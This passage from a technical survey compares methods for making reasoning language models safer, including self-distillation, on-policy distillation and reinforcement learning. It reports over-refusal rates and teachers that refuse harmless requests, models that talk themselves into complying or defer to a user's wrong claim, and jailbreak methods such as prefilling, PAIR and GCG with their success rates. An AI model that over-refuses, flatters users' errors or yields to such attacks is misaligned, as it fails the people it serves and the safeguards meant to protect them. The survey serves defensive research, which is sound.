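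The method worked less well on the R1-distilled models. That makes sense if it can only bring out refusals a model has already learned, because the developers documented no safety training for at least one of these models. Lee and colleagues rank methods by a combined failure rate, the mean of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate. ThinkSafe had the lowest rate in six of the seven main configurations, but on R1-Distill-Llama-8B it scored 19.09% and STAR-1 scored 13.59%. On that model, STAR-1's reasoning score was three points lower than ThinkSafe's, and it refused 12% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe.

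ThinkSafe also used far more data than most of the methods it was compared with. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, and SafePath, which teaches the model to open its trace with a fixed sentence about safety, has 400. When the researchers gave SafePath the same requests as ThinkSafe, SafePath's combined failure rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 20.65% to 11.50%. ThinkSafe's was 4.50%, so the extra data closed over half of the gap. The researchers did not repeat this check for STAR-1.

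Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write responses without the instruction and used the guard to select safe ones, under SafeChain's rule that all five responses to a request must be safe. The combined failure rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. If each response is safe with probability $\alpha$, a request passes with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 95% for $\alpha = 0.99$ but only 3% for $\alpha = 0.5$. The remaining examples therefore come mostly from requests that the model already handles safely. This shows that the five-response rule fails, but a less strict rule might do better. Keeping every safe response would match the lemma's ideal target exactly, and Qwen3-8B already responded safely to more than 60% of WildJailbreak requests.

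### What the model's own words protect

ThinkSafe differs from SafeChain in both who writes the examples and what they contain, since SafeChain's teacher was not instructed to refuse. Two other experiments help separate these changes and suggest that the writer's style affects reasoning ability more than safety.

In the first study, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the student s1.1-7B rewrite existing safety traces and answers in its own words. If a rewrite ran too long or drifted into commentary on the task, they used the original instead. They then trained the student on either the original or the rewritten version of three sets of demonstrations.

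| Demonstrations | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (fixed, very short reasoning) | 99.5% | 96.3% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT (structured harm assessment) | 98.4% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Before safety training, the model scored 38.3% for safety and 57.8% for reasoning. Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning ability in two of the three cases, but safety was already near its ceiling with another author's text. Xie and colleagues also report that ten examples are enough to activate refusal. So few examples cannot cover many reasoning states, so the model must be generalising from them.

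The size of these losses depends partly on the training settings. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning score by 17 points here, but lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by only three in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the learning rate was a fifth as high. The models and tests also differed. An unfamiliar style may do most of its damage when the learning rate is high.

In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write refusals under the ThinkSafe instruction, then trained each on the other's text. This made the R1-distilled model safer than training on its own text did, lowering its combined failure rate by 14.3 points instead of 8. But both models got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points.

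### How much reasoning an example needs

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests the length and content of demonstrations more directly. The researchers trained four models on 1,000 safety examples of each kind, plus 100 harmless requests to limit over-refusal. They then tested the models on 50 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, reworded to be persuasive, and rewritten repeatedly by an automated attacker.

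| Reasoning in the examples | Average length (tokens) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual safe responses | 566 | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| R1, told to refuse firmly | 397 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning by GPT-4o | 155 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
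| GPT-4o's checks of eight fixed categories | 176 | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| None, only a fixed refusal | 17 | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

*Average success rate of the three kinds of request*

Among the examples that included reasoning, the longest worked worst. The researchers traced much of this to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which a trace rejects the harmful request but considers going along with its framing, such as a role the user wants the model to play. A safety filter missed these traces while removing other flawed ones, so their share doubled from 33% to 66%. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing every other risky pattern did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the success rate from 45% to 21%. A guard's approval, which defines what is acceptable in ThinkSafe's lemma, is therefore a poor guide to whether a trace is worth imitating.

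If 155 tokens of reasoning are enough, it cannot be generally true that short demonstrations fail, but two narrower claims still hold. The first is that examples with no reasoning at all are unreliable. A model trained on them left its reasoning trace empty and refused when it identified a request as harmful. When it missed the harm, it might start reasoning as usual and comply. The examples had not shown it how to refuse after it had started reasoning, which fits the exposure-bias account well. Even so, no-reasoning examples made Qwen3-14B very safe, though its score on a coding test fell from 64% to 26%. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained on 40,000 GPT-3.5 responses.

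The other claim concerns recovery, which these tests do not measure. Let $b$ be the probability that a trace takes an unsafe turn, and $c$ the probability that the model then fails to recover. The harmful-response rate is

$$h = b \times c.$$

With $b = 0.75$ and $c = 0.8$, the harmful-response rate is 60%. Short demonstrations might reduce $b$ to 0.08 and leave $c$ unchanged, while practice in recovery might reduce $c$ to 0.085 and leave $b$ unchanged. Either change would lower the rate to 6.4%. But if an attacker supplied an unsafe opening for the trace, the model trained on short demonstrations would fail 80% of the time, and the model trained in recovery would fail 8.5% of the time. The tests also cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so they could not detect failures later in a trace.

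Harder attacks may also need more safety reasoning. *RAPO* includes a simplified model in which a request mixes one harmful concept with $k$ harmless ones, and the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. In tests of Qwen3-1.7B, attacks succeeded 9% of the time at the lowest of three levels of complexity and 58% at the highest. At the highest level, safety reasoning made up 25% of the trace when the model refused and 6% when it complied. This correlation doesn't show that more safety reasoning causes refusal, since a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety. After training on short examples, success rates were also low for persuasive and automated attacks, though the automated attacker succeeded somewhat more often against Qwen3-14B trained on short reasoning (28%) than on R1's firm refusals (18%).

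### Self-written examples are still off-policy

ThinkSafe's examples come from the student, but they are fixed, so they become less representative of the student's outputs as it trains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest regenerating the data from the updated model.

For harmful requests, the examples are off-policy from the start, because the frozen copy wrote them with an instruction that the model doesn't receive in use. Since the copy has just read that the request is harmful, it is unlikely to invent an innocent excuse for the user, as Yong and Bach's models did. Its traces are therefore unlikely to show how to retract such an excuse. Although the examples match the model's style, they leave out many of the states in which it fails.

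Adding traces that go wrong and then recover would fill this gap, but ordinary imitation would also teach the model to go wrong, as the results on weak vacillation suggest. DAgger avoids this because the learner makes the mistake itself and the expert supplies only the next choice. *STAR-S* (2026) does something similar with fixed data. Its examples can begin with flawed reasoning, but the training loss covers only the continuation. It also trains in rounds, where the model from one round writes the examples for the next and training restarts from the original model each time. This keeps the examples more recent than ThinkSafe's, although they still become outdated as the model trains within a round.

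On-policy self-distillation beat ThinkSafe in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, but it does not always make models much safer than ThinkSafe does. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that the two methods' combined failure rates were within a point of each other.

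## What changes when a teacher corrects the model's own reasoning?

A teacher model can correct a student in the states the student reaches, which a fixed set of examples cannot do. In 2026, several research groups used this idea, called on-policy distillation, for safety training. It usually made models safer than imitating fixed examples, and it sometimes damaged their reasoning less. But the experiments changed more than the training states. Most of the benefit also seems to come from the first few dozen tokens of a response, not from late reasoning.

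### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation is the closest counterpart of DAgger for language models. It repeats three steps:

1. The student writes a rollout.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and gives, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

The teacher doesn't have to write anything, because one pass over the finished text produces its probabilities at every position.

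Let $q(a \mid s)$ now be the teacher's probability for token $a$ in state $s$. A common form of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big].$$

For any given set of rollouts, this differs from $L_{\text{model}}$, the loss that counts in use, only by an amount that the student's parameters do not affect. The formula uses the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices. Many methods use the *reverse* KL, which averages over the student's:

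$$\mathrm{KL}[q\|\pi_\theta] = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|q] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose a student model has written "The user wants to get into a neighbour's email account." In this simplified example, the next token can only be "First", "But" or "Wait". "First" would begin a plan, while "But" and "Wait" would begin an objection.

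| | "First" | "But" | "Wait" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Student before training | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 3.19 |
| Student A | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Student B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Students A and B both score better than the original on both measures, but A is best by forward KL and B is best by reverse KL. A keeps both of the teacher's objections but still begins a plan a quarter of the time, while B almost always writes "But". Reverse KL penalises a student heavily for using tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability, and only lightly for neglecting one of the teacher's good options. Either loss is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters when the match is imperfect.

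A version of reverse KL that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote and treats $\log q - \log \pi_\theta$ as a reward. Before training, the reward would be $\ln 0.01 - \ln 0.80 \approx -4.4$ for "First" and about $+1.4$ for "But". The average of this reward over tokens sampled from the student equals minus the reverse KL.

On-policy distillation differs from DAgger in that the teacher gives probabilities instead of a single choice, and training discards old rollouts instead of keeping them, so DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly.

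Early work on this method in language modelling includes two 2024 papers, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models: Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes* by Agarwal and colleagues and *MiniLLM* by Gu and colleagues, which minimises reverse KL. The Thinking Machines post brought the method new attention in October 2025, using the version that needs less compute and gives a reward for each sampled token. The teacher is typically a stronger model, but in early 2026 Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the student that can see a worked solution to the problem. They called this on-policy self-distillation.

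### A copy of the model as its safety teacher

Safe responses have no worked solution to show the teacher, so OPSA, the method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gives it an instruction instead. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, and only the teacher receives the instruction. Before a harmful request, the instruction labels the request harmful and allows only a brief refusal, while before a harmless request, it labels the request safe and forbids refusal.

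The instruction is useful only if it makes the teacher safer than the student. The researchers measure this with the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. If the model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and the instruction makes 50 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 50%. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and picked the one with the highest rate.

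They also tested whether the flip rate predicts the result of training. On Qwen3-0.6B, training with three instructions with flip rates of 11%, 71% and 78% led to harmful-response rates of 73%, 11% and 5% on HarmBench. The order was the same on two other models. Over-refusal rose with the flip rate in their detailed results, although the researchers say it did not. On one set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% after training with the weakest instruction and 24% after training with the strongest.

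The main experiment compared OPSA with ThinkSafe's fixed, self-written examples.

| Model | Harmful responses: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Over-refusal: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
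| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

On average, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher on composite safety, which combines three harmful-response rates with two over-refusal rates, and 3.04 points higher on reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, harmful responses fell by ten points, but the model refused 21% of one set of harmless requests, compared with 8% after ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe removed nearly all harmful responses, and OPSA left slightly more of them. More than half of the average reasoning gain came from HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems. Without that test, the gain is 1.6 points.

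*EOPSA* later tested both methods on three models, using the official code. OPSA was again safer on all three, by 4 to 23 points. But it also refused more harmless requests on all three and had slightly lower reasoning scores on two. OPSA's safety advantage is therefore better established than its reasoning advantage.

### Results under attack

OPSA helped most against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reasoning. In this test, the opening was a single sentence announcing clear instructions for the user. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. It never succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 models after OPSA. These results don't establish that practice in recovering from mistakes made the difference, because ThinkSafe had already lowered the rate on R1-Distill-1.5B from 53.2% without such practice, and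 a one-sentence opening is only a mild test of recovery.

The results for other attacks were mixed. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording a request until it works, succeeded more often after OPSA than after ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Human-written jailbreak templates succeeded 20.9% of the time on R1-Distill-8B after OPSA and 10.8% after ThinkSafe. On all three Qwen3 models, however, the templates succeeded less often after OPSA.

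*EOPSA* tested Qwen3-4B against attacks including GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin with a harmful answer instead of reasoning. The original model resisted 79% of the GCG attacks. ThinkSafe raised this to 88%, but OPSA lowered it to 63%. Training on ordinary rollouts evidently does not protect a model from every unusual state an attacker can create.

### Did the model's own states make the difference?

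*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* presents its comparison with ThinkSafe as a test of on-policy training, but the two methods differ in four ways.

| | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Fixed responses | The student's current rollouts |
| Loss | Negative log-probability of each token in the text | Equal mix of forward and reverse KL |
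| Filtering | A classifier removes unsafe responses | None |
| Instruction for harmless requests | None | Help fully and do not refuse |

The last difference could by itself explain part of the result. Lower over-refusal accounts for about 1.2 of the 4.0 points in composite safety, and a teacher told not to refuse harmless requests would probably lower it. The loss may also matter, since a full set of probabilities contains more information than one sampled token. To isolate the effect of the states, researchers could apply the same teacher and loss to old rollouts from the original student and compare the result with training on fresh ones. The OPSA experiments did not include this test.

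It is also unclear how much the student practised reasoning late in a trace. The 4,096-token limit in the main experiment applied to tests, and the researchers do not give a limit for training rollouts. In *EOPSA*'s runs of OPSA, the average training example contained 797 tokens on Qwen3-1.7B, 410 on Qwen3-4B and 359 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Some rollouts must have been longer, but such averages suggest little practice thousands of tokens into a trace.

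### A correction in the first few tokens

The OPSA researchers attribute their results to what happens at the start of the response. They took 500 responses to harmful requests from the original Qwen3-0.6B and measured how much the teacher's probabilities differed from the model's at each position. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about position 30. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks.

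A peak in divergence over the first 10 tokens makes practice in late states seem an unlikely source of the gain, but doesn't rule it out. If the divergence were 2 at each of the first 10 tokens and 0.05 at each of the next 790, the later tokens would still supply two thirds of the total. The divergence might also be low late in a response because the teacher, having read a page of compliance, would continue to comply too. Low divergence would then mean that the teacher fails to correct the model, not that the model needs no correction.

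Training with short rollouts is a more direct test. *EOPSA* distilled Qwen3-1.7B with different limits on rollout length and measured the share of harmful requests that received safe responses.

| Maximum rollout length in training | Average of four tests | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.4% | 57.5% | 51.2% |
| 32 tokens | 80.3% | 95.5% | 68.0% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% | 97.5% | 74.4% |
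| 512 tokens | 85.1% | 99.0% | 75.2% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% | 96.5% | 70.8% |
| Limit adjusted during training | 86.1% | 97.0% | 77.2% |

Rollouts of 32 tokens produced 82% of the largest average improvement, so most of the gain did not require training on later parts of the trace. In the formula $h = b \times c$, short rollouts probably work mainly by lowering $b$, the chance that a trace takes an unsafe turn, though they may also affect $c$, the chance that the model then fails to recover.

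On WildJailbreak, which uses deceptive requests, 32 tokens produced only 65% of the largest improvement. Later states may matter more when harm is harder to recognise. The test used 250 requests, so the difference between 68.0% and 77.2% is 23 responses.

On-policy training could still have an advantage within the first 32 tokens, because the student practises on openings it wrote itself. An advantage from familiar style would not support the claim that short demonstrations fail because they leave out late reasoning.

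### Removing what should not matter

OPSA adds an instruction to the teacher's prompt, whereas Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) remove text from it in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They give the student a prompt with added text that should not change the answer, such as a user's wrong guess or a fictional story around a harmful request. The teacher, a frozen copy, gets the prompt without that text. The student responds, the teacher scores each token of the response, and training minimises the reverse KL.

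In one example, the user asked which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer and attributed a wrong answer to a leading expert. The original Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant trial and identified the right answer, but then deferred to the expert. A model trained to imitate fixed responses to the prompt without the expert's claim did the same. After on-policy training, the model gave the right answer. Deferring to the expert in this way resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found.

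| Average over three models | Before | Imitation | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer that the user suggested | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Increase caused by the suggestion | 9.7 points | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |

The second row subtracts the rate at which the models chose the same wrong answer without the suggestion. By this measure, on-policy training removed about three quarters of the effect, and imitation removed a little less than half.

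Han and colleagues report defence rates against jailbreaks near 99% for on-policy training and 87% for imitation, although their results for individual models average to 99.6% and 90%. The two methods did about equally well on a fixed set of jailbreaks. They differed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. This difference was limited to the two Qwen3 models, because none of the attacks succeeded against either defended version of gpt-oss-20b.

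This comparison is closer than the one between OPSA and ThinkSafe because imitation and on-policy training both learn from a copy of the same model with the same clean prompts. Their training settings still differed, however. Imitation in the jailbreak experiment used one response per prompt and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while on-policy training used three to eight responses per prompt at each step and a learning rate one tenth as high.

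The difference in learning rates makes the results on reasoning hard to interpret. The paper's summary mentions a 28-point drop under imitation on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. In the jailbreak experiment, imitation lowered gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 accuracy much further, from 90.6% to 6.8%, while on-policy training left it at 88.4%. A drop this large suggests that the imitation run itself went wrong, perhaps because of the high learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, both methods did similar damage. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 80.8% to 57.4% under imitation and to 59.2% under on-policy training, so on-policy data does not guarantee a small safety tax.

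Rollouts in these experiments stopped at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so they do not test very long reasoning either. In a third experiment, the teacher saw a relevant safety fact, such as that toddlers should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student had to mention such hazards unprompted. On-policy training outperformed imitation on two of three models and matched it on the other. The test covered different subjects from the training, so the models had learned more than a list of facts.

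### Changing the teacher or the tokens

Later methods keep the basic procedure but change the teacher or the tokens used in the loss. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) creates its teacher by finding the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and adding it at every token. This teacher refuses almost everything, including questions about cleaning a showerhead. To keep the student from over-refusing too, *SafeSteer* trains on only 100 harmful prompts and restricts the loss to 50 vocabulary entries related to refusal and harm, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

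On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss in general ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. All four models in the study were ordinary chat models that already refused most harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning traces.

Restricting the loss to a few tokens also changes its target. Let $p$ be the student's probability for one of the 50 tokens and $q$ the teacher's. The term $p\log(p/q)$ is smallest when

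$$\log\frac{p}{q} + 1 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q}{e} \approx 0.37\,q.$$

The loss therefore pulls the student only about a third of the way to the teacher's probability, which may help explain why the student does not learn to refuse everything. Li and colleagues removed this limit by rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to one. Three of the four models then became safer, but all four lost general ability.

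EOPSA keeps a teacher with a safety instruction but applies the loss only where the most likely tokens of teacher and student suggest a difference about safety, for instance where the student would write "First" and the teacher "But". On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about seven tokens per rollout. EOPSA scored 91.2% on safety, compared with 88.7% for OPSA, and also did better on over-refusal and reasoning. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, it refused slightly more harmless requests than OPSA did.

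An even sparser version trained only on positions where the student's most likely word was about the task, such as "start", and the teacher's was about the user's intent or the risk, such as "consider". Fewer than one token per two rollouts met this condition, yet safety reached 89.3%, compared with 83.5% for distillation on every token with the same amount of data. A few well-chosen corrections may be enough, which fits the view that safety training mostly brings out behaviour the model already has.

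*Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text. The first teacher was a copy of the model given a set of written safety principles, or constitution. After distillation, the student's responses won 65% of comparisons with the original model's on safety but only 25% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change. The student had become brief and formulaic. Its responses shared few words with the constitution, so it was not copying phrases from it. The principles had made the teacher terse and cautious, and reverse KL then pushed the student further towards the teacher's most typical responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the teacher first on a mixture of cautious and fuller responses, and report that this improved both safety and helpfulness on three models.

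These studies do not agree on which direction of KL is better.

| Method | Teacher | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OPSA | Copy with an instruction | Forward KL gave fewer harmful responses than an equal mix, but more over-refusal |
| EOPSA | Copy with an instruction | Forward KL gave the best safety and reasoning |
| SafeSteer | Copy with edited activations | Reverse KL preserved maths and coding better |
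| Constitutional distillation | Copy with written principles | Reverse KL made responses shorter and less varied |

The results for OPSA and EOPSA suggest that reverse KL is less safe than forward KL, even though reverse KL was lower for the student that had stopped writing "First" in the three-token example. The better choice probably depends on the teacher, because forward KL pushes the student to learn all of the teacher's behaviors, which is a bigger drawback when the teacher also refuses harmless requests.

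### When the teacher fails

A teacher cannot help if it is no safer than the student. Li and colleagues tried a teacher instructed to be safety-conscious and never produce harmful content. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful requests succeeded 4.5% of the time against this teacher and 4.6% against the original model, so the student had almost nothing to learn from it. Han and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for consistency training, which needs a version of the prompt that the model already responds to well. Models that have completely lost the ability to refuse, or never learned it, may therefore need an outside teacher.

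A teacher that refuses reliably when it writes the whole response may still fail when it has to continue a student's reasoning. The teacher flip rate doesn't detect this failure, because it tests only responses that the teacher writes from the beginning. *EOPSA* introduces the *teacher rescue rate* to measure it. The student writes the first $t$ tokens of each response, the teacher writes the rest, and the rate is the share of complete responses that a classifier judges safe.

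This is the same arrangement as in the proof of DAgger's bound, where the learner acts for $t$ steps and the expert finishes. The fall in the rescue rate as $t$ grows therefore shows how much damage the student's choices do even when the teacher takes over. The researchers found that this fall was steep at the start of training. They considered rollouts of 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens and chose the longest length at which the teacher rescued at least 75% of cases. At first, only 128 tokens met this threshold, but after 50 training steps the student's prefixes were safe enough to allow 1,024.

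Part of the fall may come from the student's prefix rather than from what the teacher writes. The classifier judges both together, so a prefix that already contains harmful instructions can make the response unsafe whatever the teacher adds. But the prefix can also mislead the teacher. The same problem can arise in consistency training. The teacher's prompt leaves out the user's wrong guess, but once the student has written "the user says the answer is A", the guess is in the prefix, and the teacher may give the same answer.

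On-policy distillation can do less about exposure bias when the teacher fails in states late in a rollout. Such failures could be why fixed rollouts of 1,024 tokens produced a less safe model than rollouts of 512 in the length experiment, though the difference was only 2.2 points. Starting with short rollouts and lengthening them as the student improves avoids the worst of these states early in training, but the student then gets no practice in recovering from long stretches of its original unsafe reasoning.

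Another option is to improve the teacher along with the student. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps. Compared with using a fixed teacher, this raised the average safety score from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered the average reasoning score from 60.5% to 55.4%.

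## Does safety reinforcement learning close the gap?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on reasoning traces it has just written, so the training covers any unsafe states the model reaches. In the best-matched comparison, it made models much safer than imitation did on openly harmful requests, but results on disguised requests were mixed. The feedback is sparse because a whole trace usually gets a single score. Some of the benefit may come from the judge that gives the scores rather than from training on the states the model reaches.

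### One score for a whole trace

Much of this work uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, a method from 2024. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ complete responses to the same request, each with a trace and an answer.
2. A judge gives response $i$ a score $R_i$, for example 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group and computes an *advantage*,

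$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

4. Training makes every token in a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The updated model then writes new responses. For harmless requests, the score has to reward helpful answers, or the model could learn to refuse everything.

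Like DAgger, safety reinforcement learning trains the model on states it reaches itself, but no expert labels the right action in those states. Suppose a model makes an excuse for a harmful request at token 200 of its reasoning, retracts it at token 900 and ends in a refusal at token 2,000. An expert would have objected to the excuse at token 200, but a judge that scores only the answer gives the response full reward, and training makes the excuse more probable along with the rest of the response.

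Such errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, so on average training reinforces each sentence $z$ in proportion to $-\Delta(z \mid s)$, the amount by which the sentence lowers the chance of a harmful response when this model continues. Human labellers cannot provide this information because a dangerous sentence may look harmless, as in Yamaguchi and colleagues' example about identity theft.

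Measuring how a single sentence affects the chance of harm takes many rollouts. If the sentence lowers that chance from 60% to 50%, distinguishing the effect from random variation takes about 200 rollouts with the sentence and 200 without it. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the teacher scores every token in one pass.

GRPO's original formula also gives every response the same total weight regardless of length, so each token in a 2,000-token trace counts one fortieth as much as each token in a 50-token refusal. This weakens the training signal for long reasoning. DAPO, a later variant, gives all tokens in a group the same weight.

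### Groups that teach nothing

If one response in a group of eight is safe, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the safe response has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight are harmful, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are safe, so in both cases the model learns nothing from the scores.

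Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, derive how often a group contains both kinds. If $p$ is the chance that a single response is safe, the probability is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

When $p$ is 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain no safe response.

| Chance of a safe response | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
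| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% |

*Share of groups with both safe and harmful responses*

In a preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely harmful. If every request had the same chance of a safe response, that chance would be about 8%. More likely, the model responded safely to some requests fairly often and to others almost never, and it learned nothing from the hardest requests.

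Finer scores avoid exact ties, but training can then strongly favour a harmful response because it is slightly less harmful than the others. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so only relative differences matter. If seven harmful responses score 0.01 and an eighth scores 0.03, the advantages are again +2.65 for the eighth and −0.38 for each of the others.

When the advantages are zero, any other terms in the objective take over. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for departing from a reference model, with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, and a bonus for varied output, with weight $\lambda_H$. Chen and colleagues show that if all the responses within reach are equally harmful, these terms favour the distribution

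$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

With equal weights, $\alpha$ is one half. If the reference model complies in one way 90% of the time and in another way 10% of the time, the target probabilities are 75% and 25%. The model becomes no safer, but its harmful responses become more varied. Chen and colleagues observed this on difficult requests, where the rate of harmful responses stayed high and their variety grew.

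DAPO discards uninformative groups. This avoids wasted updates but leaves the model with no training on a request until it happens to produce an acceptable response.

### Why imitation usually comes first

Training by imitation first makes safe responses common enough for reinforcement learning to use. If it raises $p$ from 2% to 20%, the share of useful groups of eight rises from 15% to 83%. MIXER began with teacher forcing for a similar reason.

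A little imitation before reinforcement learning may be enough. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only 100 harmful requests from STAR-1 for the imitation stage, which is a single update at their batch size of 128. A stronger model wrote the traces and refusals. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44% to 50% after imitation and to 93% after reinforcement learning. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, imitation produced most of the gain, raising the score from 31% to 73%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83%.

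Sun and colleagues also chose the requests for reinforcement learning by difficulty. After the imitation stage, they had the model answer each request several times. They then dropped the easiest tenth and favoured requests of average difficulty among the rest. Training on randomly chosen requests did not converge.

Chen and colleagues tested imitation plus GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The combined failure rate was 19.6% before training, 15.5% after GRPO alone and 12.5% after both.

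Their own method, Beacon, trains the model to imitate safe examples throughout reinforcement learning. For each harmful request, the model trains on its own rollouts and on a safe response from ThinkSafe's data, so it has a safe target even when all eight of its rollouts are harmful. Adding these examples raised the share of safe rollouts from 24% to 50%. The full method had a combined failure rate of 1.9%, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. Beacon also changed the scoring of harmless requests, so the examples do not account for the whole improvement.

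### The same requests under both methods

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia and colleagues trained models on the same STAR-1 requests by imitation and by reinforcement learning. In imitation, the models trained for five passes over DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own traces and answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored each trace and answer together. The reinforcement learning used REINFORCE++, which also uses normalised advantages.

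| | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 92.0% | 46.3% | 30.5% |
| + imitation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 92.3% | 49.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 40.6% |
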